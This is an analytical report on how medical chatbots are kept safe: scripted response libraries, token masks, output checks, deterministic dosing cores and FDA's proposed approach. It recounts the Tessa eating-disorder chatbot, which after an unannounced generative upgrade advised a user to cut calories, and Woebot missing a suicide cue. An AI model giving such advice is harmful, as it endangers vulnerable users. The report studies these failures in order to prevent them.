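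The classifier probably made more errors with real users than in the final test. Gretz and colleagues took 200 messages from actual conversations and paired each with the concern that the classifier had chosen. In half of the pairs, they then replaced that concern with a randomly chosen one. Three people judged whether the message and concern in each pair meant the same thing. The classifier was right on 85% of the pairs, which leaves 30 errors. A randomly chosen concern will rarely fit a message, so most of the errors were probably among the 100 pairs that kept the classifier's choice. The error rate for real messages could therefore be as high as 30%, compared with 12% in the final test. The sample gave rarer concerns as much weight as common ones, so the rate for a typical message may have been lower.

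When no concern passed the threshold, Vira displayed the three most likely ones as a menu, with a "none of these" option. This is a good compromise between answering and referring, because users know what they meant to ask. A drug company's chatbot could also show the stored question above every answer. A patient who asked about acetaminophen but was matched to "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" could then tell that the answer was about the wrong drug.

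### What users thought of it

In Weeks (2023), *Usability and Credibility of a COVID-19 Vaccine Chatbot*, 58 young adults and health workers rated the chatbot Vira, and 11 people gave interviews. The average usability score was 70.2 out of 100. Most (88%) found Vira easy to navigate, but only half agreed that it understood them well. Health workers wanted more detailed answers that took account of what the person already knew. One young woman, speaking about chatbots in general, said she would want to ask about her own health, which a library of answers written for everyone can't easily cover.

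The ratings provide little evidence about the people Vira was meant to persuade. Of the 58 who completed the questionnaire, 55 had already been vaccinated, and the researchers had excluded anyone who would definitely refuse. Nobody measured whether Vira changed anyone's mind or led anyone to get a vaccine, and Weeks calls for randomized studies to find out.

Vira also needed constant additions. Its list of concerns started at 100 and nearly doubled within about a year, as new variants and booster shots raised new questions. Gretz and colleagues tested four programs that searched the conversations for new concerns, and the best found only about 45% of the important ones each month. Their test used standard settings and older software, so current models would probably do better. But someone still has to write each answer, so a person who asked about the Omicron variant on the day it made the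 news could not have received an approved reply, however well the matching worked.

### Woebot and its scripts

Woebot was an app for people with anxiety or low mood, which guided them through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy. Its maker, Woebot Health, explained that staff wrote every line, clinicians reviewed it, and the app never generated new sentences. The conversation followed a large decision tree, with classifiers to work out which branch a user's message belonged on. About 1.5 million people had used the app, according to CBS News' *Can AI help fill the therapist shortage?*

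CBS's medical correspondent tested Woebot's classifier by pretending to be depressed. When he wrote that he couldn't do anything about his problem and would "jump that bridge" when he came to it, Woebot offered him a list of helplines. When he typed only the phrase about the bridge, Woebot didn't offer the list. The same approved list was available both times, but whether a suicidal person would have seen it depended on the classifier.

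Scripts can also feel impersonal. A Scientific American journalist who tried Woebot and a similar app, Wysa, found that they responded in much the same way whatever the problem was. Monika Ostroff, a social worker who runs an eating disorders organization, complained to CBS that scripted chatbots always give the same answer to the same message. Vira's designers reduced the repetition by approving several versions of each answer and having the software choose one at random, but this doesn't tailor the answer to the person using it.

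### Scripted and generative versions compared

Woebot Health ran a randomized trial to test whether a generative version would do better than the scripted one. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*. In October 2023 they recruited 160 US adults, gave 81 the generative version and 79 the scripted one, and followed them for two weeks. They excluded people who had a plan or intent to end their lives, or who had attempted suicide in the past year.

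Both versions asked how users felt, helped them challenge negative thoughts and had them write down things they were grateful for. The generative version used two early OpenAI models, mainly text-davinci-003, with several safeguards. One classifier stopped messages about self-harm or harming others from reaching the model, and another caught off-topic messages. The model's instructions prohibited diagnoses and medical advice. Software then checked each reply for banned words and correct formatting before the user saw it.

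| | Generative version | Scripted version |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the chatbot restated correctly, according to the user | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Satisfaction, out of 32 | 23.5 | 24 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end, out of 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Messages exchanged | 267 | 342 |

The large difference is in the first row. After a user described a problem, the chatbot restated it and asked whether it had understood correctly. The scripted version first had to sort the problem into a category, and users rejected its restatement almost a third of the time. Yet they were just as satisfied as users of the generative version and felt as strong a bond. In the generative group, 66% correctly guessed which version they had, compared with 34% in the scripted group. This would be expected if about two-thirds of each group simply assumed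 they had the generative version.

Two team members reviewed each of the 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the four rules against diagnosis, medical advice, offensive language and answering off-topic questions, but they marked four replies as undesirable. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written a message in Spanish. In the fourth, a user had written only that they were "hungover", and the reply suggested that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories". That would be a terrible thing to tell someone with a drinking problem, but none of the four rules prohibited it. The paper is inconsistent about whether any rules were broken, since its limitations section mentions "3 instances of a guardrail break", apparently the Spanish replies.

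Zero failures in 2,207 replies doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the replies were independent of one another, the highest failure rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1-0.05^{1/2207}\approx 0.14\%.$$

A chatbot that sent 10,000 replies a day could therefore have up to 14 failures a day. The scripted version can't have this kind of failure, but its mistakes about what was troubling the user were far more common. The trial was too small to compare the groups statistically and didn't measure whether anyone's anxiety or mood improved over the two weeks. Woebot Health paid for the trial, and all fifteen authors worked there at the time.

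For a mood app, the generative version's rarer failures are probably worth accepting, since a chatbot that misunderstands almost a third of problems isn't much help. The warfarin question is different because people ask it in far fewer ways and a wrong answer can cause serious bleeding.

### Why Woebot closed

Woebot Health shut the app down on June 30, 2025, four years after raising $90 million in a single funding round, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA's requirements for marketing authorization. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that these requirements were already a problem before the company tried to add generative AI. FDA also hadn't explained how developers should test products based on language models, which made the next version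 hard to plan.

This is the founder's account, and competition may have mattered too, since by 2025 anyone could discuss their anxiety with a general chatbot for free. But the account suggests that approved wording does little to reduce the regulatory burden. The FDA decides whether software is a medical device mainly by its intended use, and scripting a treatment for depression doesn't change that use.

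### Tessa, before the vendor changed it

Tessa was a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders in young women. Researchers wrote its conversations, and X2AI, later renamed Cass, ran the software. Before its public launch, the researchers read the transcripts to find replies that had gone wrong. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe what they found in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*.

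Some of the worst replies were encouraging. Tessa asked users what made them feel good about themselves, and one answered that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements. The scripted reply was "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user, asked to set a small goal for healthy eating, wrote "Don't eat." Tessa told her to pat herself on the back for her hard work. An expert had written both replies to follow the answers most people would give, and they would have been harmless after those answers.

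The team replaced much of the praise with neutral wording and chose between replies using software that detected whether a message was positive or negative. The neutral wording was safer but not always adequate. The new reply to "Don't eat" thanked the user for thinking about the question. It no longer praised her for starving herself, but it didn't address the starvation either.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it included that detection software, and cites the reply about great qualities as evidence. But the software doesn't seem to have caused that reply. Chan and colleagues list it among the remedies for such replies, and the problem was the use of a single standard reply to every possible message.

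Reviewing the transcripts took little time. Seven people covered 52,129 user comments in at most 60 hours over six months, not counting meetings and rewriting. In the 26,305 comments received after March 10, 2020, they found only minor errors. In their January 2022 paper, Chan and colleagues still recommended regularly reviewing a finished chatbot, because any later change could introduce new problems.

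### Tessa, after the change

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, began offering Tessa to the public the next month, according to WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023). Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) is the main source for what followed. In 2022, Cass gave Tessa a "systems upgrade" that included a generative AI question-and-answer feature. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

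The first known complaint came in October 2022, when Ostroff sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa encouraged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as chips with fruit. Cass quickly removed the wording. Rauws said it was part of the prewritten script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the research team, denied that her team had written it. Rauws also described a second incident, in early 2023, that did involve the generative feature. Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant.

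In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from years of disordered eating, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. After some follow-up questions, it advised her to lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. CBS News reports that it also suggested measuring her body fat with calipers. This advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

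The generative feature is the most likely source of the diet advice, but the published accounts don't prove it. Fitzsimmons-Craft called it her "best estimation", and Cass didn't respond to CBS. The people responsible couldn't agree on which sentences were in the script, which anyone could have checked quickly by searching a proper response library.

NEDA was also closing its telephone helpline at the time, and had told volunteers that it would turn to Tessa and other automated tools. Thompson later said that the two decisions were separate. Either way, a response library relies on having people to refer users to, and closing the helpline would leave NEDA with fewer of them.

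A similar chatbot, JEM, has given only scripted replies. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) covers its first six months in each country. If JEM can't match a message, it displays a fixed apology, suggests using its buttons and lists crisis services. About 92% of the 230 people who completed a survey found the information they wanted, and no user reported harm. But the survey was optional and JEM had 8,194 sessions in that time, so the results probably leave out people who gave up in frustration. Nobody monitored the conversations live.

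### Keeping control of changes

The researchers had tested a scripted version of Tessa, but NEDA ended up offering one with a generative feature under the same name. Evidence about the scripted version, including a trial in which it reduced women's concerns about their weight and shape, did not show how the generative feature would perform. Approval should therefore apply to a particular version of the library and the software, and lapse when either changes in a way that could affect the answers.

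A contract can require the vendor to get written permission for such changes, but the operator shouldn't have to rely on the vendor to report them. The operator can use software it controls to compare every outgoing reply with the library and block any that doesn't match exactly, after allowing for details such as the user's name. This check is easy to build because the list of permitted replies is finite. It would have blocked Tessa's first generated sentence, regardless of the contract's terms.

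That check can't detect a change in how the software chooses among approved answers. If a vendor replaces the model that produces the vectors, every similarity score changes, and a threshold of 0.9 may let through far more bad matches. The operator should keep a few hundred test questions with known correct answers, including some that the library doesn't cover, and run them after every update. The test questions should include both "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and the version about acetaminophen.

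Small corrections need a quicker review. If new phrasings of a question each required a full review, the operator would soon stop adding them. A single clinician could approve a new phrasing, while a new answer would go through the usual reviewers. Any feature that lets the chatbot write its own text should count as a new product.

### True sentences that add up to a bad answer

Response libraries face a more basic objection, which is that approved sentences can mislead even when every one of them is true. Suppose a library stores these four sentences separately, and software combines them to suit each question:

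- Ibuprofen relieves most headaches.
- Ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding in people who take warfarin.
- Doctors sometimes prescribe ibuprofen with warfarin and monitor the patient closely.
- Keep taking your warfarin, and ask your pharmacist which painkiller is safe for you.

The software could show the warfarin patient with a headache only the first and third sentences. Both are true, but together they sound like permission. If it shows all four with the warning last, a patient in a hurry may stop reading before reaching the warning. If it shows only the warning and leaves out the instruction to keep taking warfarin, a frightened patient may stop taking it and risk a blood clot.

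A reviewer who approves the sentences one by one can't prevent this. Four sentences can form 64 answers, counting every selection and order, and ten can form 9,864,100, so the reviewer will have read almost none of them. FDA looks beyond individual statements and judges a drug ad by its net impression. The half-truth rule in securities law similarly depends on what a speaker leaves out.

The best solution is to approve whole answers. The reviewer then reads exactly what the patient will read and can judge the impression it leaves. For the warfarin question, the approved answer might be: "Don't take ibuprofen while you take warfarin unless your doctor has agreed to it. Together they can cause serious bleeding. Keep taking your warfarin, and ask your pharmacist which painkiller is safe for you." The software may not shorten, reorder or add to this answer.

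Using whole answers solves the problem of combining sentences, but an approved answer may still not suit the person who receives it. Tessa's praise was a complete reply written by an expert, and it did harm because it followed the wrong message. The reviewer should therefore approve each answer only for specific questions and patients. For example, a general answer about headaches could be approved only for people who don't take blood thinners.

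Such conditions make the library larger. If five yes-or-no facts about a patient could each change the advice, there are 32 combinations. Most of them won't need their own answer, since a patient on warfarin should get the same warning about ibuprofen whether or not they have asthma. A pharmacist can handle the rare combinations.

Follow-up questions are harder. Suppose the patient reads the warning and types, "What about just one?" Software that matches each message separately might choose the library's dosage entry, "The usual adult dose is one 200 mg tablet every four to six hours." That entry is accurate and complete, and a reviewer could reasonably have approved it for the general public, but right after the warning it sounds like permission to take one tablet.

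The chatbot can avoid this by recording that the patient takes warfarin and excluding every answer not approved for such patients. A current language model could also choose the answer. It would read the whole conversation but could output only the number of a stored answer or a referral code. It would probably match questions much better than Vira's classifier did, and the patient would still see only text that a person had approved.

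## Models that write under enforced limits

A response library can't answer a question that nobody anticipated. Developers can instead let the model write new text within limits that software enforces. Constrained decoding blocks forbidden tokens as the model writes. An output check tests the finished text before the user sees it. With a fixed core, the model handles only the conversation and doesn't make the most important decision.

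### Blocking tokens

To block tokens, software sets the probability of every token that the template doesn't allow to zero, then rescales the others so that they add up to 1. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a blocked one, the new probability is

$$p'_i=\frac{m_i\,p_i}{\sum_j m_j\,p_j}$$

Suppose a model is filling in the category on a lung cancer screening report. The allowed categories include "3", which normally means another scan in six months, and "4A", which normally means one in three months. The model gives a probability of 0.5 to the word "probably", 0.2 to "3" and 0.3 to "4A". The template doesn't allow "probably", so a mask removes it and rescales the other two, raising "3" to 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and "4A" to 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The report will now certainly contain an allowed category, but "4A" is still one and a half times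 as likely as "3", so the mask has added no information about which category is true.

A mask can also turn a cautious answer into a dangerous one, because it works one token at a time. For example, a chatbot might be allowed to answer the warfarin question only with "Safe" or "Unsafe". Without the mask, the model would write "Safe only if your doctor agrees to monitor you" 60% of the time and "Unsafe" 40% of the time. The cautious answer starts with an allowed word, so the mask allows "Safe" and blocks the rest of the sentence. The developer can avoid this by choosing options that need no qualification, such as "Ask your doctor first".

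### Filling in a lung report

In *Cross-Institutional Structured Radiology Reporting for Lung Cancer Screening*, Niu, Kaviani and colleagues (2024) used constrained decoding to turn radiologists' free-text reports into structured ones. Two radiologists drew up a template of about 30 items, such as a nodule's position, size and shape, with a list or range of allowed values for each. The software copies the template's fixed text and has the model fill only the gaps. For the lobe of the lung, the first token has to be "right", "left", "null" or the start of "lingula". If "right" has the highest probability, the software discards every option that begins differently and moves on to the next token.

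Niu and colleagues tested this on 500 reports from two hospitals, comparing the output with structured versions that people had prepared. The table shows F1 scores for the first hospital. An F1 score combines the share of the model's entries that were correct with the share of the correct entries it found.

| Model | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 87.2% | 97.6% |
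| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 84.1% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 61.9% | 80.3% |

The mask helped all three models, perhaps partly because software can't convert a badly formatted answer into a report. The results are free of hallucinations, as Niu and colleagues describe them, only in the sense that nothing outside the lists can appear. The smallest and largest models both followed the template perfectly, but the smallest made far more mistakes. A model can follow the template and still place a nodule in the wrong lobe, because that lobe is also an allowed value.

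### When the right answer isn't on the list

The paper's list of lobes contains "right lower lobe" twice and leaves out "left lower lobe". This is almost certainly a typing error, because the paper's results include a count of nodules in the left lower lobe. In working software, the same error would prevent even a perfect model from correctly reporting a nodule there.

Lists more often omit an entry for "cannot determine". Suppose a report is too vague to support any category, and the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "cannot determine", 0.06 to "3" and 0.04 to "4A". If the list lacks "cannot determine", the mask raises "3" to 0.6 and "4A" to 0.4. Software that always takes the most probable token then enters "3", and the doctor who reads it can't tell that the model had put 90% of its probability on "cannot determine".

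Most of the lists that Niu and colleagues used include "null", which covers items that the original report doesn't mention. Lists also need an entry for uncertainty. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (Delbrouck, Xu and colleagues, 2025) labels each disease in a chest X-ray report as present, absent or uncertain. One of its examples describes a dense area in the lung as probably fluid, with pneumonia as another possibility. The dense area is labeled "present", while fluid and pneumonia are both labeled "uncertain". With only "present" and "absent" to choose from, a model would have to either diagnose pneumonia or rule it out. The extra labels made the task slightly harder, and the F1 score of the classifier that assigned them fell from 0.84 to 0.79, but that drop is worth accepting to avoid inventing a diagnosis.

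Developers can also record how much probability the mask removes. In the example of the vague report it removes 0.9, which is a good reason to send the case to a radiologist. The measure is crude, because the model may only favor a different wording, as with "probably". But it takes almost no effort to collect, and developers could use it to find lists that lack an entry.

### Valid answers that are wrong

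Newer models rarely get the format wrong, even without a mask. In *Multi-RADS Synthetic Radiology Report Dataset and Head-to-Head Benchmarking* (Bose, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), models read 1,600 invented radiology reports and assigned each a category from one of ten systems, including BI-RADS. The prompt contained the rules and an instruction to output only a category.

| | Valid categories | Correct categories |
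|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.8% | 81.1% |
| 41 open model configurations, combined | 96.8% | 61.1% |

A mask would have fixed the format of about three of GPT-5.2's answers. The other 300 or so errors were valid categories that didn't fit the report. On the most complex systems, the open models' combined accuracy fell to 49.4%, although most of their output was still valid.

These figures may overstate the models' performance. The scoring merged subcategories, so a model that answered 4A for a 4B case got full credit. AI models, including GPT-5.2, also wrote the reports, though radiologists checked and corrected them. But GPT-5.2 is about a year old, and current models would probably score higher.

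Limits on the output can also change how well a model does the task. *Influence of structured output constraints* (Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 100 requests for scans. Each model chose the type of scan, the body region, the contrast phases (the timing of images relative to an injected dye) and the urgency, once in free text and once in a fixed format with predefined options. GPT-5-Thinking got all four right for 76% of the requests in free text but only 53% in the fixed format. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 53% in free text to 66% in the fixed format. The three open models' scores changed by at most three percentage points.

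Neither GPT-5-Thinking nor Gemini had a mask, so their results are not evidence that masks damage some models. The researchers used both through their ordinary web interfaces and described the format in the prompt. Only the open models had software that blocked tokens. Gemini's improvement could be chance, since its confidence intervals overlap, and the study's rule was to disregard such differences. GPT-5-Thinking's decline is larger, but the grading may have contributed to it. Radiologists judged all the free-text answers by hand, whereas software first compared the structured answers with a reference and the radiologists reviewed only the mismatches.

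The open models' totals stayed steady, but some of their results on individual fields changed. With the mask, gpt-oss-120b dropped from 85.9% to 72.0% on contrast phases and rose from 51% to 61% on urgency. A developer should therefore test each field with and without the limits, and repeat the test after changing models. Letting the model reason in free text first and applying the mask only to the final entry may also help. Bose and colleagues found that open models with a reasoning mode switched on were right 68.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% without it, though the two groups didn't contain exactly the same models.

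### Format inertia

Developers can also train a model to follow a format, but this can make its output less useful in ways that a format test won't detect. In *Format Inertia*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models to question patients before a doctor's appointment. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 followed all the format rules in 36.1% of its turns and drew out information useful for a diagnosis in 87.2%. After training on 1,000 dialogues, it followed the rules in 96.0% of turns, but the share that drew out useful information fell to 82.4%. Training on 8,000 lowered that share further, to 81.1%.

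The trained models tended to repeat themselves late in long conversations. A repeated question is correctly formatted, but it annoys the patient and gives the doctor no new information. Lim and colleagues blame the training data, which consisted mostly of short dialogues and so had few examples of what to ask later on. When they trained the same model on a balanced mix of short and long dialogues, 96.7% of its turns followed the rules and 89.1% were useful.

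Format inertia occurred without a mask, so it isn't a side effect of constrained decoding. An operator that measured only the format would have judged the original training very successful.

### Checking the answer before the user sees it

In a typical output check, software picks out each claim in the answer, finds the relevant part of the label and decides whether the two agree. If they don't, the software can block the answer, have the model rewrite it or send it to a person.

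Lopez-Martinez (2024), in *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion*, built a check at Amazon to detect answers that promote drugs for unapproved uses. It works in four steps:

1. Software corrects the spelling of the user's question.
2. Two small models find the names of drugs and diseases in the answer.
3. Software matches those names to entries in FDA's database of labels.
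4. If the answer mentions a disease that isn't among the drug's approved uses, another model decides whether the answer recommends the drug for it.

Lopez-Martinez tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with 14,300 questions about 35 drugs and their known off-label uses. The check flagged 15.4% of the answers, including recommendations of lorazepam, an anti-anxiety drug, for insomnia. Human reviewers then examined a random sample of 2,000 answers. In that sample, 85.75% of the flagged answers were off-label recommendations, and the check had caught 80.47% of all such recommendations. If those rates hold for the full set, the check raised about 310 false alarms and missed about 460 off-label recommendations.

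### What false alarms cost

Lopez-Martinez chose questions likely to produce off-label answers. In ordinary use such answers would be rarer, and a larger share of the alarms would be false. The figures above imply that the check wrongly flags about 2.6% of acceptable answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and 1% of them are off-label recommendations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
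| Off-label recommendations | 80 | 20 |
| Acceptable answers | 260 | 9,640 |

Three out of four alarms would be false. A pharmacist who spent five minutes on each would need about 28 hours to review one day's alarms. The operator could block every flagged answer automatically, but then 260 people a day would lose an acceptable answer. And 20 people would still receive an off-label recommendation, which they might trust more because the company advertises that it checks its answers.

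Some of the 80 correct alarms would do little good either. Strong evidence can support an off-label use, and flagging an answer about one may protect the company more than the patient.

### What the check misses

The Amazon check compares diseases with approved uses but doesn't test for problems with age, sex, dosage or contraindications. If the warfarin patient asked about a headache and the chatbot answered "Take ibuprofen", the check would pass the answer because relieving headaches is an approved use of ibuprofen.

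To catch that answer, software would need information about the patient's other drugs and would have to check the label's section on interactions. It would also have to detect what the answer leaves out, which a claim-by-claim comparison can't do. For known dangers, the operator can write rules about required content. For example, a rule could require the approved warning about bleeding whenever the conversation mentions warfarin and the answer mentions ibuprofen. Software can enforce this reliably when both names appear, but not if the patient writes only "my blood thinner".

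A current language model could probably check more than the small models of 2024. It could read the whole conversation and answer a narrow question, such as whether the reply encourages a patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen. Lim and colleagues provide some support for this, having used a language model to judge whether each question was useful for diagnosis. When they compared 240 of its judgments with those of two medical experts, agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But judging one question about one turn is easier than judging the net impression of a long answer, and a checker built on the same model as the writer may share its mistakes.

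### A drug company's chatbot

*Experiences Developing an AI Chatbot in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, by Abedu, Owolabi and colleagues, describes a drug-information chatbot from 2026 that combines stored answers with newly written ones. They built it with a global drug company, and two of them work at Sandoz, a generic drug maker. The chatbot is subject to a Canadian consistency standard based on the product monograph, Canada's counterpart of the label.

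The chatbot first looks for the user's question among the company's frequently asked questions. If it finds a match, it bases its reply on the stored answer. Otherwise, software retrieves passages from the monograph and approved websites, and a model writes an answer from them. When a drug comes in several forms, the chatbot asks which one the user means, because the storage instructions for a tablet may not apply to an injection.

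Some pages on the approved websites were unsuitable. A search for a drug's generic name sometimes returned details of another manufacturer's version, which can have different inactive ingredients or strengths. The company's experts noticed the problem, and the software now ranks the company's own information first, followed by regulators' pages.

The prompt instructs the model to use only the approved sources, but nothing enforces this. The closest thing to an output check is a confidence score shown beside each answer. For newly written answers, the score is based on how closely the retrieved passages match, how reliable the websites are and how probable the model's tokens were. None of these establishes that the answer agrees with the monograph. "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" and "Ibuprofen is not safe with warfarin" differ by one word, so a similarity measure could easily give them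 similar scores.

Abedu and colleagues expect users not to rely on an answer with a score of 50%, but some will. It would be safer to withhold answers that score below a threshold the operator has tested, as with a response library. The paper gives no accuracy figures.

A better feature is that the chatbot also checks what the user writes. Drug companies must report serious side effects to the regulator, so a separate model looks for signs of them in each message, including indirect ones such as a medicated patch that keeps falling off. If the model finds one, the chatbot explains how to report it and withholds advice that might be unsafe, and software sends a record to the company's safety staff. Checking only the chatbot's answer would miss that a patient who asks about ibuprofen and adds "I've had nosebleeds since Tuesday" needs help with the nosebleeds first.

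### UpDoc, an insulin app with a separate calculator

UpDoc is a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. FDA cleared it as a drug dose calculator on December 23, 2025 (*510(k) Premarket Notification*). The company, also called UpDoc, first publicized the clearance in June 2026, when it announced what it called the first FDA-cleared platform of its kind (UpDoc, 2026). According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company describes the app as the first medical device software with language models that talk to patients.

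FDA's public documents describe a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service" but never mention a language model. Another law firm, Steptoe, explains that the language model handles the conversation while a locked, deterministic algorithm sets the dose. Deterministic means that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

UpDoc's *510(k) Summary* (2025) describes how its software adjusts insulin doses. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rules for changing the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by speaking, chatting or typing them in, and a connected meter can also supply the readings. The software then calculates the next dose according to the clinician's plan. No single change can exceed 20% unless the clinician decides otherwise. If the patient reports a symptom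 that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The lock is a good solution to the problem of the missing category. The designers made the app stop when a symptom isn't on its list, instead of trying to list every symptom.

### How a correct calculation can give the wrong dose

The calculator can only use the numbers it receives. Suppose a patient takes 20 units of insulin, and the plan raises the dose by 10% if the average of three morning readings is above 130. The readings are 118, 122 and 120, so the average is 120 and the dose should stay the same. If the app mishears "one eighteen" as "one eighty", the average becomes

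$$\frac{180+122+120}{3}\approx 141,$$

and the dose rises to 22 units. The algorithm has worked perfectly, and the patient takes more insulin than the plan intended.

The limits reduce the harm from such mistakes. Under the default setting, one error can't raise a 20-unit dose above 24 units. Repeated errors could raise it further, and four 20% increases would roughly double it, but the clinician's maximum caps the dose. The app should also show each number and ask the patient to confirm it before calculating anything.

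Symptoms are harder to confirm. Someone with low blood sugar might say "I'm a bit wobbly this morning". According to the summary, UpDoc only records whether symptoms are present and doesn't interpret them. But something has to recognize that "wobbly" may be a symptom. If the conversation software treats the remark as small talk, the calculator never receives the symptom and the lock never engages.

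The model could also distort the result when relaying it to the patient, for example by adding that it's fine to skip a dose. The safest arrangement is for the app to display the calculated dose in a fixed sentence that the model can't edit, and to block any other dose from the conversation. FDA's documents don't specify whether UpDoc does this.

### What FDA reviewed

UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It compared its device with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator. Patients enter data into d-Nav with a keypad or from a meter, so UpDoc's spoken and written conversation is one of the main differences between the two.

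UpDoc did no clinical testing. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* reports that the company tested the software and its cybersecurity, and had patients and clinicians try the critical tasks. FDA found they could use the app safely, but the summary gives no error rates. This evidence is reasonable for the calculator, since engineers can test a deterministic algorithm thoroughly without patients, but weaker for the conversation, where people can describe the same symptom in many ways.

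The clearance also lets UpDoc add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, new ways of entering data and further dosing features without a new application, provided that it passes tests agreed in advance. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, and imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly. The summary includes no comparable standard for how accurately the app interprets speech, although adding Mandarin would affect that accuracy far more than it would affect the arithmetic.

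### What each design leaves to the model

| Design | What it guarantees | What the model still does |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | The output fits the template | Chooses among the allowed entries |
| Output check | Flagged answers don't reach the user unless someone releases them | Writes everything that the check doesn't test or fails to flag |
| Fixed core | The same inputs always produce the same decision | Turns the patient's words into inputs and may explain the result |

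For the warfarin question, a fixed core is the best starting point, because pharmacists already have tables of drug interactions. Bose and colleagues similarly suggest that language models could extract the findings from a radiology report and rule-based software could then assign the category. A patient might ask, "Can I take Advil with my blood thinner?" The model would identify Advil as ibuprofen and ask which blood thinner the patient takes. Constrained decoding would limit the model's entries to listed drugs or "not sure". Software would then look up the pair and display the approved warning, so the model would never decide whether the combination was safe.

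The main danger is that the model fails to record a drug. If the patient mentioned warfarin ten messages ago and the model missed it, the chatbot won't look it up in the table. The chatbot mustn't present this as "no interaction found". It should show the patient the list of drugs it has recorded and ask whether any are missing.

A fixed core also limits what a product can do, and companies will want their products to do more. Steptoe expects each of UpDoc's successors to let the model make a little more of the decision. UpDoc itself is already moving that way. In September 2026, it announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had chosen it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system (UpDoc, 2026). Such a system could still keep the maximum dose in separate software that the model can't change.

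## Approving the system instead of its sentences

A regulator can also approve a chatbot without approving its individual sentences. Under system approval, the company shows through tests how the whole product behaves, and the product may then generate wording the regulator hasn't reviewed. This approach is more familiar to FDA's device reviewers than approving sentences would be, because most medical devices already reach the market on evidence of how they perform.

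FDA's August 2026 discussion paper describes how this might work for generative AI. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and it doesn't address whether FDA already has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the key guidance documents only years later.

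### Risk by activity and consequence

FDA's possible framework rates each function of a product on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts. It may give information, direct the user to do something, act under a clinician's supervision or act entirely on its own. The second is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, gives examples from FDA's discussion paper.

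| What the software does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or advises | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain, or how to adjust insulin |
| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Sending too many people to a doctor also counts as a harm. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists unnecessary care, anxiety and loss of trust among the effects FDA is considering.

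On the first scale, "Ibuprofen can make bleeding more likely while you take warfarin" is information, while "Don't take ibuprofen" directs the patient. The second answer would rate as riskier, although it is clearer and probably safer. This could tempt a company to make its chatbot vague. FDA guards against the simplest way to do this, since adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make an answer count as less directive. It would also consider whether a conversation that starts with general information could end with the chatbot giving instructions.

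In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), filed on the October 19 deadline, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that companies may design products around the category boundaries. The Chamber, a business lobby whose members include device makers and model developers, wants objective criteria with worked examples, which would help both companies and reviewers. Covington points out that FDA hasn't specified how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device risk classes.

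### An exam for the whole product

FDA is considering a two-stage competency assessment. In the first stage, benchmarking, the company tests the finished product on a large set of questions. Testing only the foundation model, the general-purpose model that the product uses, wouldn't be enough.

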